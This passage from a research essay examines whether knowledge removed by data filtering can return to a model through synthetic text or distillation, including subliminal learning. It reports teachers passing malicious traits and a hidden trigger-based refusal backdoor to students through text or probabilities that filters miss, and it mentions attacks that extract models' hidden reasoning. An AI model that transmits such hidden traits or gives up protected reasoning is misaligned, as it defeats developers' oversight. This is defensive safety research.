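where *p* is the student's probability, *q* is the teacher's, and the sum runs over all of the roughly 152,000 entries *v* in the vocabulary. The sum is zero when the two models agree, and training reduces it. No other reward was involved. The teacher did not even send words. It sent internal activations, from which the software reconstructed the probabilities. Both teachers were Reflection's own, so Beam illustrates the method and is not evidence of a leak.

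A text filter can catch little here. It can check the prompts and the student's writing, but a student trained on filtered data writes about indigo without the removed knowledge, and the correction is in numbers that a text filter doesn't check.

This route has two limits. First, the teacher corrects only the contexts that occur, so a student that never writes about dyeing gets no direct lesson in it. Second, under the formula above, the push on each word is proportional to the student's probability for it, so a word the student gives very low probability becomes more likely only slowly. These limits don't settle whether a teacher can also pass something on through text on unrelated subjects, as *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports for behavioral traits.

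### What filtering guarantees, and how a generator weakens it

The guarantee that Rosati and colleagues proved for perfect filtering can be written in symbols. Let H be the hazardous data, S the text that the developer keeps, and θ the weights of a model trained on S alone. If S is independent of H, then

I(H;θ) = 0.

The symbol I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose an outsider knows only that the deleted manuals all name the same ingredient, which is equally likely to be any of four. Two yes-or-no questions would identify it, so the uncertainty is 2 bits. If all four are still equally likely after the outsider studies the model's weights, the weights hold 0 bits of information about the manuals.

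The proof relies on the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem that processing data, which includes training on it, cannot add information about something the data does not depend on.

Now add Y, the output of a generator that trained on H. The student's weights depend on S and Y together, and the same theorem gives

I(H;θ) ≤ I(H;S,Y) = I(H;S) + I(H;Y|S) = I(H;Y|S).

The middle step splits the information that S and Y contain about H into what S provides and what Y adds. I(H;S) is zero because H and S are independent. The other term, I(H;Y|S), is the information that the generator's output adds about the hazardous data for someone who already has all the retained text. This term is 2 bits if the output names the dyer's ingredient. It is 1 bit if the output has an even chance of naming the ingredient and otherwise contains nothing relevant. For distillation on probabilities, Y has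 to include both the probabilities and the text they apply to.

The result is an upper limit, because a student may fail to learn what Y contains. A positive value therefore does not prove that the knowledge returned, but the developer can no longer guarantee that the student has none of it. Even a perfect filter on the web crawl would not restore that guarantee, because the crawl affects only S.

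*Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Synthetic Data in LLM Post-Training* (Gan and Liu, 2024) defines the "information gain" of synthetic data as what the generator adds beyond its prompt, and argues that a larger gain helps the student model generalize. If so, a developer who wants better data has a reason to let the generator add more. The paper tests this theory only on simple statistical simulations, and its measure counts random variation in wording as well as facts. The measure also doesn't separate hazardous additions from useful ones, so a developer can't use it to estimate how much hazardous knowledge the generator adds, I(H;Y|S).

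#### The independence assumption

Real training text shares information with hazardous text because both describe the same world, often in the work of the same scientists. News reports summarize papers that the filter removed, and ordinary textbooks explain the principles behind them. Even after the filter has removed every manual, a museum page that calls lime "the dyer's friend" makes one of the four ingredients more likely. I(H;S) is therefore greater than zero even without a generator, and the limit becomes I(H;S) + I(H;Y|S). Documents that the filter misses increase I(H;S) further.

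Hazardous knowledge can also come from the starting weights. Rosati and colleagues assume that training begins from weights that are independent of the hazardous data. This holds for a model that starts from random weights, but not for one built on another company's unfiltered model. Ovadia and colleagues, for example, built their cybersecurity models on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, so filtering the new training data could not have made I(H;θ) zero unless Alibaba had filtered as well.

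#### Zero information and zero capability

Even if I(H;θ) were zero, the model might still be capable of what the developer wanted to prevent. Rosati and colleagues treat H as a random sample of hazardous documents, so zero information means only that the weights do not depend on which documents were drawn. For example, a model that had learned general chemistry might work out that indigo needs an alkali and a reducing agent. It could then give instructions for dyeing cloth, even though its weights held no information about which manuals the developer deleted.

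Image generators can likewise learn to produce unsafe images without recognizable examples in their training data. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that models still produced unsafe images when researchers had excluded every training image that any of their automated judges flagged. Using real instead of synthetic training images raised the unsafe rate to 23.1%. The result may not carry over to hazardous knowledge in text, because an unsafe picture can be a new combination of familiar things, whereas a laboratory protocol depends on exact details.

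### An invented calculation

The figures below are invented to show how the quantities interact, because the mathematics doesn't determine how much hazardous text a generator might add in practice. The number of hazardous tokens left in a dataset is the total number of tokens, times the share that is hazardous, times the share of hazardous text that the filter misses.

| Data | Tokens | Hazardous share | Hazardous tokens | Recall | Left after filtering |
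|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 10 trillion | 0.01% | 1 billion | 99% | 10 million |
| Synthetic text, no filter | 1 trillion | 0.005% | 50 million | 0% | 50 million |
| Synthetic text, filtered | 1 trillion | 0.005% | 50 million | 90% | 5 million |

In this example, the synthetic text is a tenth the size of the web text and half as hazardous per token as the web text was before filtering. It still contributes 50 million of the 60 million hazardous tokens in the final mix, because the developer filtered only the web text. Improving the web filter from 99% to 99.9% recall would remove another 9 million tokens. Filtering the synthetic text with only 90% recall would remove 45 million and bring the total down to 15 million.

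The 0.005% is a guess. The true share could be far lower, because generators tend to underproduce rare material. Yu and Xiong cite research in which models trained on other models' output gradually lost such material. A developer who asks only for mathematics may get almost nothing hazardous, while one who asks for advanced virology problems may get much more than 0.005%.

What the student will be able to do depends partly on how varied the text is, so token counts alone do not predict it. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) found that continuing to train a model on a small set of documents was an ineffective way to teach it their contents, and that it worked better to have a generator expand the documents into a larger, more varied corpus first. Five million synthetic tokens that explain one procedure in many ways could therefore teach the student more than it would learn from 10 million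 tokens of web text in which each detail appears only once, but 50 million tokens that repeat one well-known fact would add only that fact.

The format of synthetic text also matters, and some formats work less well than ordinary web pages. In Niklaus and colleagues' tests, students trained partly on synthetic tutorials averaged 14.3 points, compared with 13.8 for a strong set of ordinary web pages. Textbook-style passages of knowledge extracted from a page averaged only 11.8. Some synthetic text is also wrong, and a student gains little from learning a recipe with the wrong ingredient.

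Timing may matter most for synthetic data, because so much of it is used late in training. Rosati and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has a single adjustable number. One hazardous example moves the number, and each later harmless example shrinks the effect by a fixed fraction. If that fraction is 10%, fifty harmless examples reduce the effect to about 0.5% of its original size. The number still holds exactly the same information about the hazardous example, because that information is in its sign. In experiments with a 160-million-parameter language model, the researchers found that material placed later in training generally took less retraining to recover. Those experiments used news classification and restaurant descriptions, so the size of the effect for hazardous knowledge is unknown.

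The tokens that a filter misses are also not a random sample. A count of 5 million missed tokens could describe passing mentions of little use to anyone, or complete explanations in a form that the filter was never trained to recognize.

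## Has filtered knowledge been seen to return through model-written text?

A search found no published experiment that directly tests whether filtered knowledge returns through model-written text, although a company may have run one privately. The indirect evidence comes from three studies with other aims. In the closest one, researchers took models trained on filtered data and trained them further on deliberately false biology papers written by another model. The models' scores for proxy knowledge often rose. The other two studies found that model-written lessons and reasoning traces made student models better at cybersecurity, but nobody is known to have filtered those models' earlier training data.

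### What a direct test would involve

A direct test would start with three copies of one filtered base model. Two generator models would write training text from the same prompts and source pages. The generators would differ only in that the first had learned the removed subject in training, while the second had trained on filtered data. One copy of the base model would train on text from the first generator, and another on the same amount of text from the second. The third copy would train on filtered human writing, to show the effect of extra training alone.

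If the student whose generator had knowledge of the removed subject scored higher on that subject, its advantage would have to come from the generator's knowledge or from chance. The score would reflect both facts that the generator wrote down and anything the student absorbed from text on unrelated subjects, which researchers call subliminal learning. With two more copies of the student, the researchers could run the developer's filter over the synthetic text before training and measure how much it catches.

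Most of the materials for this test are public. EleutherAI's web page for *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the baseline model in the Deep Ignorance experiment, lists filtered and unfiltered versions of the same 6.9-billion-parameter model, saved before and after mid-training. O'Brien and colleagues used about 15,600 GPU-hours to train one version from start to finish. Mid-training used one eleventh of the tokens, so repeating only that stage would take about 1,400 GPU-hours.

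Finding suitable generators would be harder. The filtered and unfiltered models are a well-matched pair, but EleutherAI warns that they often produce repetitive text and do not follow instructions. They would first need instruction training that does not restore the biology knowledge that filtering removed. Even then, the unfiltered model would have less biology knowledge than the generators developers use. It scored 36% on the fill-in version of WMDP-Bio, compared with 46% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a released model of similar size. A stronger generator would have more knowledge to pass on, but there would be no filtered version of it for comparison.

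The test would also detect only a fairly large effect. On the fill-in questions, the unfiltered model scores 12 percentage points higher than the strongly filtered one. With 1,076 questions, two students' scores would have to differ by roughly 4 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. So a comparison of one pair of students could detect the recovery of a third of the lost score, but might easily miss the recovery of a tenth.

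### Filtered models trained on false biology

O'Brien and colleagues came closest to this test while trying to strengthen filtering. They reasoned that a model taught false biology might resist learning the truth later even better than a model taught nothing about the subject. Researchers at Anthropic had already made a similar idea work on a small scale.

The researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the collection of 24,453 biology papers that their filter was built to recognize, and had it write two false versions of the collection. For the weakly altered version, they told Claude to write text that would seem plausible to a non-expert, leaving common knowledge alone and changing anything at college level or above by replacing numbers, technical terms and the names of organisms, genes and chemicals. Claude could also invent words. A sample passage in the prompt describes anthrax bacteria, which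 are really rod-shaped, as cone-shaped and growing in small, orange, square colonies.

For the strongly altered version, Claude was instructed to keep each paragraph's subject but replace the information about it with high-school material on the parts of a cell, making the result "somewhat nonsensical". The prompt's sample passage calls the anthrax bacterium "a nuclear, cellular, acidic, mitochondrial virus".

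The team mixed each version into the mid-training data of a strongly filtered model. Each version held an estimated 150 million tokens, or 0.3% of the mid-training data. This assumes the rewrites were about as long as the original papers, which come to 305 million tokens over two passes.

These models seemed to learn slightly more slowly when the team later retrained them on genuine papers, at least as measured by multiple-choice questions. On the other tests the false papers did not help, and they often raised the filtered models' scores for proxy knowledge. The paper presents the results only as a chart, without the underlying scores. EleutherAI publishes scores for 15 models from the project but not for these two, so it is hard to tell how large the increase was or whether it exceeded the ordinary variation between training runs.

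### Better guessing or surviving facts?

O'Brien and colleagues did not expect this result. They suspect that the false papers familiarized the models with the language of biology, which helped them pick the likely answer even when they didn't know it. They also suspect that the false claims were inconsistent with each other, because Claude altered each document separately. That inconsistency could explain why the papers didn't suppress knowledge, but not why scores went up.

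There is good evidence that WMDP-Bio scores can rise without any new knowledge. In a separate check, the team trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on about 99,000 multiple-choice examples from MMLU's training set, after removing any that their blocklist flagged. Both models' scores rose by about 2 points.

EleutherAI's scores from before and after mid-training point the same way. Both filtered models in this table started from the same saved model.

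| Mid-training data | Multiple choice, before | Multiple choice, after | Fill-in, before | Fill-in, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.25% | 42.97% | 36.06% | 36.34% |
| Strong filter | 33.29% | 35.37% | 25.65% | 24.44% |
| Weak filter | 33.29% | 33.99% | 25.65% | 26.77% |

The unfiltered model gained almost 5 points on multiple choice and almost nothing on the fill-in questions. Mid-training included more than 8 billion tokens of instruction examples, many of them multiple-choice, so the model had probably become better at taking multiple-choice tests. The strongly filtered model gained 2 points on multiple choice and lost 1 on fill-in. Changes of a point or two could be due to chance on tests of this length.

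None of this quite fits the false papers, which offered biological vocabulary but no practice with multiple-choice questions. We also don't know whether vocabulary alone helps. One possible sign that it does comes from 405 questions that three other language models had answered correctly from the options alone. The unfiltered model scored 73% on these and the strongly filtered model 49%. If these questions can be answered by guessing, familiarity with biology seems to help a model guess. But the three models may have picked the right option because they recognized a true statement, in which case the filtered model did worse because it lacked knowledge.

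The other possibility is that some true content survived the rewriting. The original papers include those from which the WMDP-Bio questions were written, so even a few surviving facts could have helped answer them. The prompt for the weakly altered version instructed Claude to preserve common knowledge and gave it little reason to change historical facts, which the test also covers. Even the nonsensical sample passage correctly names the bacterium as the cause of anthrax and mentions a real laboratory method for detecting it. Replacing names can also leave the relationships between things intact. The paper does not report how much true content remained.

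However, the filtered models still lagged behind the unfiltered one even after training on the genuine papers twice. Models should learn less from a corrupted copy, although the same text may have more effect in mid-training than in later fine-tuning. Better guessing therefore seems more likely to explain most of the increase, though chance is also a serious possibility.

If surviving facts explained the higher scores, the weakly altered papers should have raised scores more than the strongly altered ones, and the fill-in scores should have risen along with the multiple-choice scores. If the models had only become better at guessing, false versions of unrelated biology papers should have raised scores just as much. The team already had 66,360 general biology papers, chosen to avoid the test's topics, that it could use for this comparison.

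O'Brien and colleagues have released both models, so anyone can test them. Testers would first need to settle whether the false papers were part of mid-training, according to the paper, or post-training, according to the release notes.

Even proof that facts survived would not show that a generator had restored knowledge from memory, because Claude was given each hazardous-subject paper and could have taken the facts from it. The experiment would then show that a model told to destroy information can leave some of it behind. That matters to a developer who hopes to make hazardous documents safe by rewriting them, but it provides little evidence about whether a generator would add hazardous details to a harmless document.

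### Cybersecurity lessons written by a model

Ovadia and colleagues' cybersecurity models show how much a modest amount of model-written text can improve a model's performance in a specialist subject. Their mid-training set held roughly 1.2 billion tokens, judging by their statement that a 2.4-billion-token comparison set was about twice as large. Mid-training the 8-billion-parameter model on their set took a little over two hours on a single machine with eight GPUs.

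Mid-training and the later stages raised Qwen3-8B's average score across 13 cybersecurity tests from 48.6% to 61.7%, and Qwen3-32B's from 54.6% to 63.2%. Both models made nearly all of their gains before the last stage, which used general examples of preferred answers.

The gains were uneven. More than a quarter of the smaller model's average improvement came from one test, on identifying the attack techniques in a piece of threat intelligence, where its score rose from 9.4% to 57.3%. Its score on the computer-security questions in MMLU rose only from 78.0% to 83.4%. The largest gains came on questions whose answers depend on specialist catalogs and labels, which the training text had covered thoroughly.

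Much of this knowledge probably came from the human-written documents the team gave the generator, Qwen3-30B-A3B. These included public records of software flaws, catalogs of attack techniques, rules for detecting intrusions, and official guidance. The generator always had one of these documents to work from, and when it had to explain a severity score or a technical code, the prompt supplied the correct values.

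The larger student's success also suggests that the knowledge came from the source documents. The generator uses only 3 billion of its parameters for each token and belongs to the same family as the 32-billion-parameter student, so it seems unlikely to have known much about security that the student didn't. The tests also draw on some of the same public catalogs and records as the source documents, so a student that learned those documents well should improve on the tests.

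But the source documents explain only part of the improvement, and something about rewriting them also helped. The team trained another copy of the 8-billion-parameter base model on 2.4 billion tokens of ordinary cybersecurity text, including the source documents, and then gave it the same fine-tuning. This copy improved on Qwen3-8B but did worse than the model trained on synthetic text on nearly every test.

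The difference could come from the variety of the synthetic text, or from explanations and missing details that the generator added from memory. The comparison cannot separate these explanations, because the synthetic text differed from the ordinary text in both respects. The generator also influenced the student trained on ordinary text, because the shared fine-tuning data included conversations that the generator had written.

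Quality control would not have removed accurate details that the generator added from memory. Qwen3-30B-A3B scored its own output for factual accuracy, relevance, coherence and three other qualities, and the team discarded anything with an overall score below 8 out of 10. None of the six scores specifically measured whether each claim came from the source document, and an accurate addition might even have raised the overall score. Ovadia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully measure how the choice of generator affected the results.

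Practice with the test format is a weaker explanation here than it was for the false biology papers, because the team told the generator not to write multiple-choice questions. They also removed flaw records that appear in the tests and any training example that shared a run of 13 words with a test question or answer. These steps removed about 3.8% of the candidate examples. The team acknowledges that paraphrased test material could have remained. A developer searching synthetic text for known hazardous passages would have the same problem, because a generator can reword the same content.

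The main limitation of this result as evidence about filtering is that the student models already had a good deal of cybersecurity knowledge. Their developer, Alibaba, is not known to have removed the subject from their training data. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from drawing out this existing knowledge. A filtered model would have less to draw out, so the 13-point gain does not estimate how much such a model would recover.

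The project is also a poor example of accidental restoration, because the team deliberately chose expert documents to teach security. One source, Atomic Red Team, is a library of small tests that imitate attackers' methods so that defenders can check their systems. A developer filtering out offensive cyber knowledge might well have removed it. The closest parallel is a company that filters its web pages but later adds rewritten specialist documents to mid-training without filtering them. To learn whether the generator added anything that wasn't in the documents, researchers would need to give the same documents to a second generator that had not been trained on security material, then compare the models trained on each generator's output.

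### Reasoning traces compared with summaries

OpenAI has compared two kinds of model-written training text more directly. Its November 2026 post, *Combatting adversarial distillation*, argues that the exact reasoning traces of OpenAI's models need protection for cybersecurity reasons. OpenAI uses "adversarial distillation" to mean training a model on another developer's outputs without permission.

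*OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) describes a comparison of student models trained on coding and defensive security work. Some learned from exact reasoning traces and others from high-level summaries. After supervised fine-tuning and a small amount of reinforcement learning, the models trained on exact traces did better. O'Shei gives no scores, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

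The result is consistent with traces containing useful material that shorter versions leave out. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published two months earlier, describes people who had tricked its models into reproducing the models' hidden reasoning. It similarly warns that such reasoning "can reveal information withheld from the final answer".

But a trace differs from a summary in more than its facts. It is usually longer, so a student sees more text for each problem. It also shows a method for breaking a task into parts, testing ideas and recovering from mistakes. By learning that method, a student could become much better at finding software flaws without learning any new facts about security. If traces mainly teach method, a filtered student would become better at using information that someone gives it but would still lack the removed facts, whereas traces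 that mainly carry facts would undo the filtering.

The comparison can't distinguish between these, and nothing in O'Shei's account suggests that OpenAI had filtered the students' earlier training data. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to stop competitors from copying its models, which is a reason to want the scores, though the result could still be right. A more informative experiment would use a filtered student and rewrite the summaries to include every fact in the traces. If the traces still had an advantage, it would have to come from their method or length.

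OpenAI has made its own models' reasoning traces harder to obtain. In an internal test reported by O'Shei, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra. This doesn't restrict access to traces from open-weight models, because anyone who runs one can read and save its full reasoning.

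## Does a generator pass on only what it writes, or also what it knows?

A developer can keep hazardous knowledge out of a student by filtering the generator's output, provided the generator passes on only what it writes. Even a perfect filter would not be enough if the generator also passed on knowledge that doesn't appear in its text.

The evidence so far is mostly reassuring for facts in ordinary text. Student models have picked up preferences from text on unrelated subjects, and in one experiment they became better at counting letters, but nobody has shown a specific technical fact passing this way. Distillation on next-token probabilities looks less safe, because in an artificial test students recovered arbitrary facts that the researchers had left out of their training data.

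### A capability that the student did not inherit

The best evidence that a student learns only what its teacher expresses comes from research on unlearning, which usually hides a capability without removing it. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) asked whether a new model trained to imitate an unlearned one learns only the visible behavior or also the hidden capability.

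They began with a model of 100 million parameters, pretrained on 2 billion tokens, half English and half Korean. Korean stood in for the hazardous knowledge. They then suppressed the model's Korean with three unlearning methods. One of these trains the model to treat every next token as equally likely when it reads Korean, while keeping its English predictions the same. This took 100 training steps and very few labeled examples. The model could no longer predict Korean text, but its weights still held much of the Korean it had learned.

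Next, the researchers created a student with the same architecture and new random weights. They trained it to match the suppressed teacher's next-token probabilities on the original mixture of text. Although half of that text was Korean, the teacher's probabilities gave the student almost no help in predicting Korean.

Finally, they retrained both models on about 8 million tokens of Korean. They tried ten learning rates and used the best result at each point, as a determined attacker would. The teacher recovered its Korean quickly and the student much more slowly. In some cases the student was nearly as slow as a model trained from scratch on English alone, which is what a perfect filter would have produced.

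The same thing happened with arithmetic in 300-million-parameter models, where the researchers tried to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. The most successful unlearning method cut the teacher's accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to about 1%, and that teacher's student was slow to relearn them. Another method left the teacher with 6.8% accuracy on the removed operations and only 62% on the ones it was meant to keep. That teacher's student relearned the removed operations faster than the first student did, but still more slowly than its own teacher.

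Lee and colleagues also tested whether a model's weights can hold more than its behavior shows. They trained two models to imitate the English-only model, one starting from random weights and the other from the weights of the bilingual model. Both ended up with almost exactly the same outputs as the English-only model, on Korean text as well as English. When the researchers retrained them on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned much faster. Its weights held something that didn't show in its outputs, and a student model trained only on those outputs has no obvious way to get it.

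### How far the Korean result reaches

These models are very small, and even the larger size has less than a twentieth of the parameters of the Deep Ignorance models. Korean and multiplication are also broad abilities that took up a large share of the training data, whereas hazardous knowledge may depend on a few facts from rare documents. A search found no replication at a larger scale.

Lee and colleagues did test a 2-billion-parameter model, Google's Gemma 2, on the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP, but they used a cheaper version of the method. Instead of starting from random weights, the student starts from a damaged copy of the teacher:

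student's starting weights = (1 − α) × teacher's weights + αβ × random noise.

With α = 1 and β = 1, the student is completely new. For the WMDP test, the researchers set α to 0.25 and β to 0, which shrinks every weight to three quarters of its value and adds no noise. They then repaired the model by distillation, using far less text than the original pretraining. The resulting model resisted retraining better than a model given unlearning alone, but it lost almost 5 points on MMLU. Because the student started from a shrunken copy of the teacher's weights, the test doesn't show what a completely new student would inherit.

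Relearning speed is also an imperfect measure of what a model already knew. Rosati and colleagues changed how fast a model relearned by rewriting its weights in an equivalent form, without changing what it knew at the start.

The most important limit of the Korean experiment is that Lee and colleagues trained the teacher not to use Korean, even when it was reading Korean. An ordinary generator has had no such training and might well answer questions about the removed subject, but the developer asks it only about other things. The experiment shows that a student does not readily inherit a capability that its teacher has stopped expressing. It leaves open what a student inherits from a teacher that would express the knowledge but is never asked about it.

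### Preferences carried by unrelated text

Cloud and colleagues first reported subliminal learning, the transfer of a trait through unrelated text, in 2025. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) describe the main experiment in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. The researchers instructed a teacher model to love owls, then had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any output that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. The student became much more likely than before to name the owl when asked for its favorite animal.

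In a similar experiment in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), the original model chose the cat in 3.1% of its answers. A student trained on number sequences from a teacher that preferred cats chose it in 91.1%. A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher with no such preference, chose it in 2.9%, so training on numbers did not by itself cause the preference.

Traits, including malicious behavior as well as animal preferences, have also passed through computer code and reasoning traces. The case closest to a developer rewriting web pages is in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), where a teacher model with a favorite animal paraphrased ordinary sentences. The student picked up the preference even though the researchers had checked that the paraphrases were faithful and removed those that hinted at the animal. The preference transferred strongly for two of the five animals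 tested, weakly for two, and not detectably for one. The experiment used one small model, GPT-4.1 nano, as both teacher and student.

### Why a shared starting point helps

In the original experiments, the effect disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues offer a theoretical reason, which is easiest to follow when training reduces the squared difference between the two models' outputs.

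Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and training then moves the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On any input, the two models' outputs now differ by about *J*Δ, where *J* records how much each output changes when each weight changes. If the student takes one small training step of size η to reduce the difference, its weights move by η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ. To see whether this movement is towards the teacher, we multiply it by Δ, which gives

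Δᵀ(η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ) = η‖*J*Δ‖².

The right-hand side is a square, so it cannot be negative. The step therefore moves the student towards the teacher or has no effect, whatever the input is about. If the models had different starting weights, each would have its own *J*, the expression would no longer be a square, and the step could also move the student away from the teacher.

A very simple model illustrates the theory's guarantee and its limits. Its output is *ax*₁ + *bx*₂, and both weights, *a* and *b*, start at 0. The teacher learns a task that changes only *b*, which becomes 1. The student never sees that task. It trains only on the input *x*₁ = *x*₂ = 1, for which the teacher's output is 1. A training step of size ½ raises both of the student's weights to ½, so it gains half of what the teacher learned, along with an error in *a*. If the input had been *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0, the teacher's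 output would have been 0 and the student would have learned nothing. The student therefore moves closer to the teacher overall, but it may acquire any particular ability imperfectly or not at all.

Blank and colleagues found that instructing the teacher to love an animal has much the same effect as adding one fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to its internal activations. The student learns a similar vector. When the researchers removed this vector from the teacher while it was writing, almost none of the preference passed to the student. They could also predict which preferences would fail to pass. Adding the vector for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs to the original model did not make it favor that animal, and students did not learn to favor it either.

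If steering vectors were the whole explanation, hazardous knowledge would be less of a worry. A steering vector can make a model favor something it already knows about, but it seems poorly suited to teaching the model an unfamiliar procedure with many steps.

### Transfer between different models

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that using a generator from another company weakens subliminal learning but does not rule it out. They used small open models, mainly with 160 million parameters, whose developers had trained several versions with different starting weights or with the same data in a different order. In the experiments, they trained student models on number sequences generated by teacher models that favored a particular animal.

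The table gives the share of training runs in which the student became more likely than any control student to name the animal, and the typical size of the increase in those runs.

| What teacher and student shared | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
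| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Preferences also passed between models of different sizes and between two model families with different architectures. Transfer is therefore much stronger when models share a starting point, but it does not require one. The largest effects between different models of this family often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability, so they may overstate the effect in practice. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites other work in which traits passed between models when the prompts covered a wide range of subjects, as a developer's synthetic data usually does.

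The signal in the numbers can be simple. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched only how often the teacher used each number. In the 160-million-parameter models, this kept 40% to 92% of the effect seen when teacher and student were the same model. In a family of 1-billion-parameter models, it kept 5% to 36%. A slight bias towards certain numbers may be enough to make a student favour bears, but it is hard to see how it could convey a laboratory method.

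On-policy distillation, in which the teacher supplies only probabilities for the student's own text, transferred preferences between different models more reliably. The researchers screened the text for animal words, but the preference still transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Much of the signal came from the teacher's probabilities for animal names. When the researchers excluded those names from training, the effect shrank sharply, and in one pair of different-sized models it almost vanished. The preference was therefore largely explicit in the teacher's probabilities, which a text filter doesn't check.

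### Have facts or technical skills passed this way?

Most of this research concerns preferences, and a student model can come to prefer owls or cats without learning anything new about them. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested skills instead in *Beyond Owls*.

Researchers fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to count letters, such as how often "e" appears in a list of eleven words. This teacher then answered 11,000 everyday requests, and the researchers removed anything to do with counting letters or spelling. A student, which was a copy of the original model trained on the remaining answers, improved from 27.3% to 44.1% accuracy at counting letters. When the researchers trained only the parts of both models that relate words to each other, the student reached 59.8% and the teacher 95.2%. A control student trained on answers from the original model did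 not improve.

The teacher passed on a real skill, letter counting, through ordinary text. The best instructions the researchers could write raised the original model's accuracy to only 29.8%, and the best steering vector they could find raised it to 48.8%. The original model could already count letters to some extent, though, so the teacher's answers strengthened an existing ability. The skill also did not transfer to a different model, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, which scored 9.5% after training on the teacher's answers and 9.3% after training on the control answers. Nemotron reached 80.9% when the researchers taught it letter counting directly.

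To test whether a teacher passes on an entirely new skill, Dubiński and colleagues built a tiny neural network with random weights that turns four whole numbers into four others. They trained the teacher on 50,000 examples until it could predict the network's outputs well. They then trained a student only on the teacher's answers to everyday requests and its continuations of word lists, with all digits removed. The student learned to reply with four numbers, but its predictions were no better than always guessing the average.

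The student did better when trained on the teacher's next-token probabilities for the same text. Its predictions explained 38% of the variation in the correct answers, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula. The researchers repeated this with two more random networks, and both times the student did slightly worse than the formula but better than guessing the average. A student can therefore learn a new skill from a teacher's probabilities, but it learns the skill weakly.

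Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, came closest to testing whether scientific knowledge transfers. They trained teacher models on exam questions, had them write 3,000 number sequences, and trained student models on the numbers alone. They conclude that knowledge of the exams passed to the students, but their results are weaker than this conclusion suggests.

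One exam was GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. The smallest student improved from 26.3% to 29.8%. A control student, whose teacher had not been trained on the exam, reached 28.3%. The difference is 1.5 points, or three questions out of 198, and all three scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing.

The difference was larger on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, where the student scored 56.3% and the control student 47.4%. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of questions. But the teacher was trained on different questions from those in the test, so the student may have become better at answering multiple-choice questions instead of learning facts. The scores of two larger students from another model family hardly changed. The researchers ran most of their tests only once and tried the control on only one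 student, so nobody knows how much the scores would vary between training runs.

Another result from the same work may be more relevant to facts. The researchers trained teachers to refuse any request containing a secret trigger, such as a particular number, and to behave normally otherwise. Students trained on the teachers' text did not learn to do this. They refused 1.7% of requests with a trigger, compared with 2.2% for the original models. Some students trained on the teachers' probabilities did learn it, and one refused 85.5% of the time.

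A fact is more like this hidden rule than like a love of owls. A preference may slightly affect everything a model writes, whereas knowing what goes into a dye makes little difference until someone mentions dyeing. If the comparison holds, facts should be among the hardest things to pass on through unrelated text, though they might still pass in very large datasets. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a request contained a woman's name, and a student model picked up this rule through plain number sequences. But it took 4.5 million sequences, 50 times as many as the researchers used when the student learned from probabilities, and the student followed the rule at most 17% of the time.

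### Facts recovered from probabilities

Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, tested whether student models can recover facts they were never shown. They generated 6,000 random sequences of numbers and randomly assigned each one of 1,000 labels. Because the labels were random, a model could only learn the pairs by memorizing them. They trained GPT-2 as the teacher on all the pairs, then trained students of the same design on the teacher's probabilities for some of the sequences and tested them on the others.

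A student trained on 20% of the sequences correctly labeled 21% of the rest. This rose to 52% when it was trained on 50% of the sequences, and to 65% when it was trained on 80%. Guessing would have scored 0.1%.

The researchers' simplest case shows how a student model can learn answers that its teacher never gave it. Suppose the teacher has 1,600 weights and has memorized about 2,000 random yes-or-no answers. For each answer, it produces a score by multiplying each input by its weight and adding the results. A student given the exact scores for 1,600 of the answers has 1,600 equations in 1,600 unknowns. It can solve them for the teacher's weights and then work out the remaining 400 or so answers. The yes-or-no answers alone would not be enough, because they contain much less information than the scores.

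This is the clearest known exception to the idea that a teacher must write a fact down to pass it on. But the conditions were unusually favorable. The student saw many other items from the same memorized set, whereas a developer who filters out a subject would try to show the student nothing from it. The student also learned from all 1,000 probabilities for each item, adjusted so that even the small ones counted. Behrens and Zdeborová suspect the effect may fail if the student sees only the largest probabilities, which is all that some distillation methods keep.

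Their result is compatible with the Korean experiment. A student that learns from probabilities can reconstruct how its teacher would respond to inputs that never came up in training. The suppressed teacher would have responded badly to Korean, so its student had little Korean to reconstruct. An ordinary generator that learned hazardous material would respond with that material, so the Korean experiment isn't evidence that such a generator is safe to distill from. The risk is greatest when the student learns from probabilities.

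### Facts and general skill

How much a filter on the generator's output can achieve depends on whether the student lacks a fact or a skill. A student may be able to work out from general chemistry that the dyer's vat needs an alkali, but it can't work out that the deleted manuals recommend lime, how much to use, or how long to wait. A student trained on text can learn such details only if they are written down, in one document or across several. Except for students trained on probabilities, a filter that caught every such passage would keep the details out, as far as anyone has shown.

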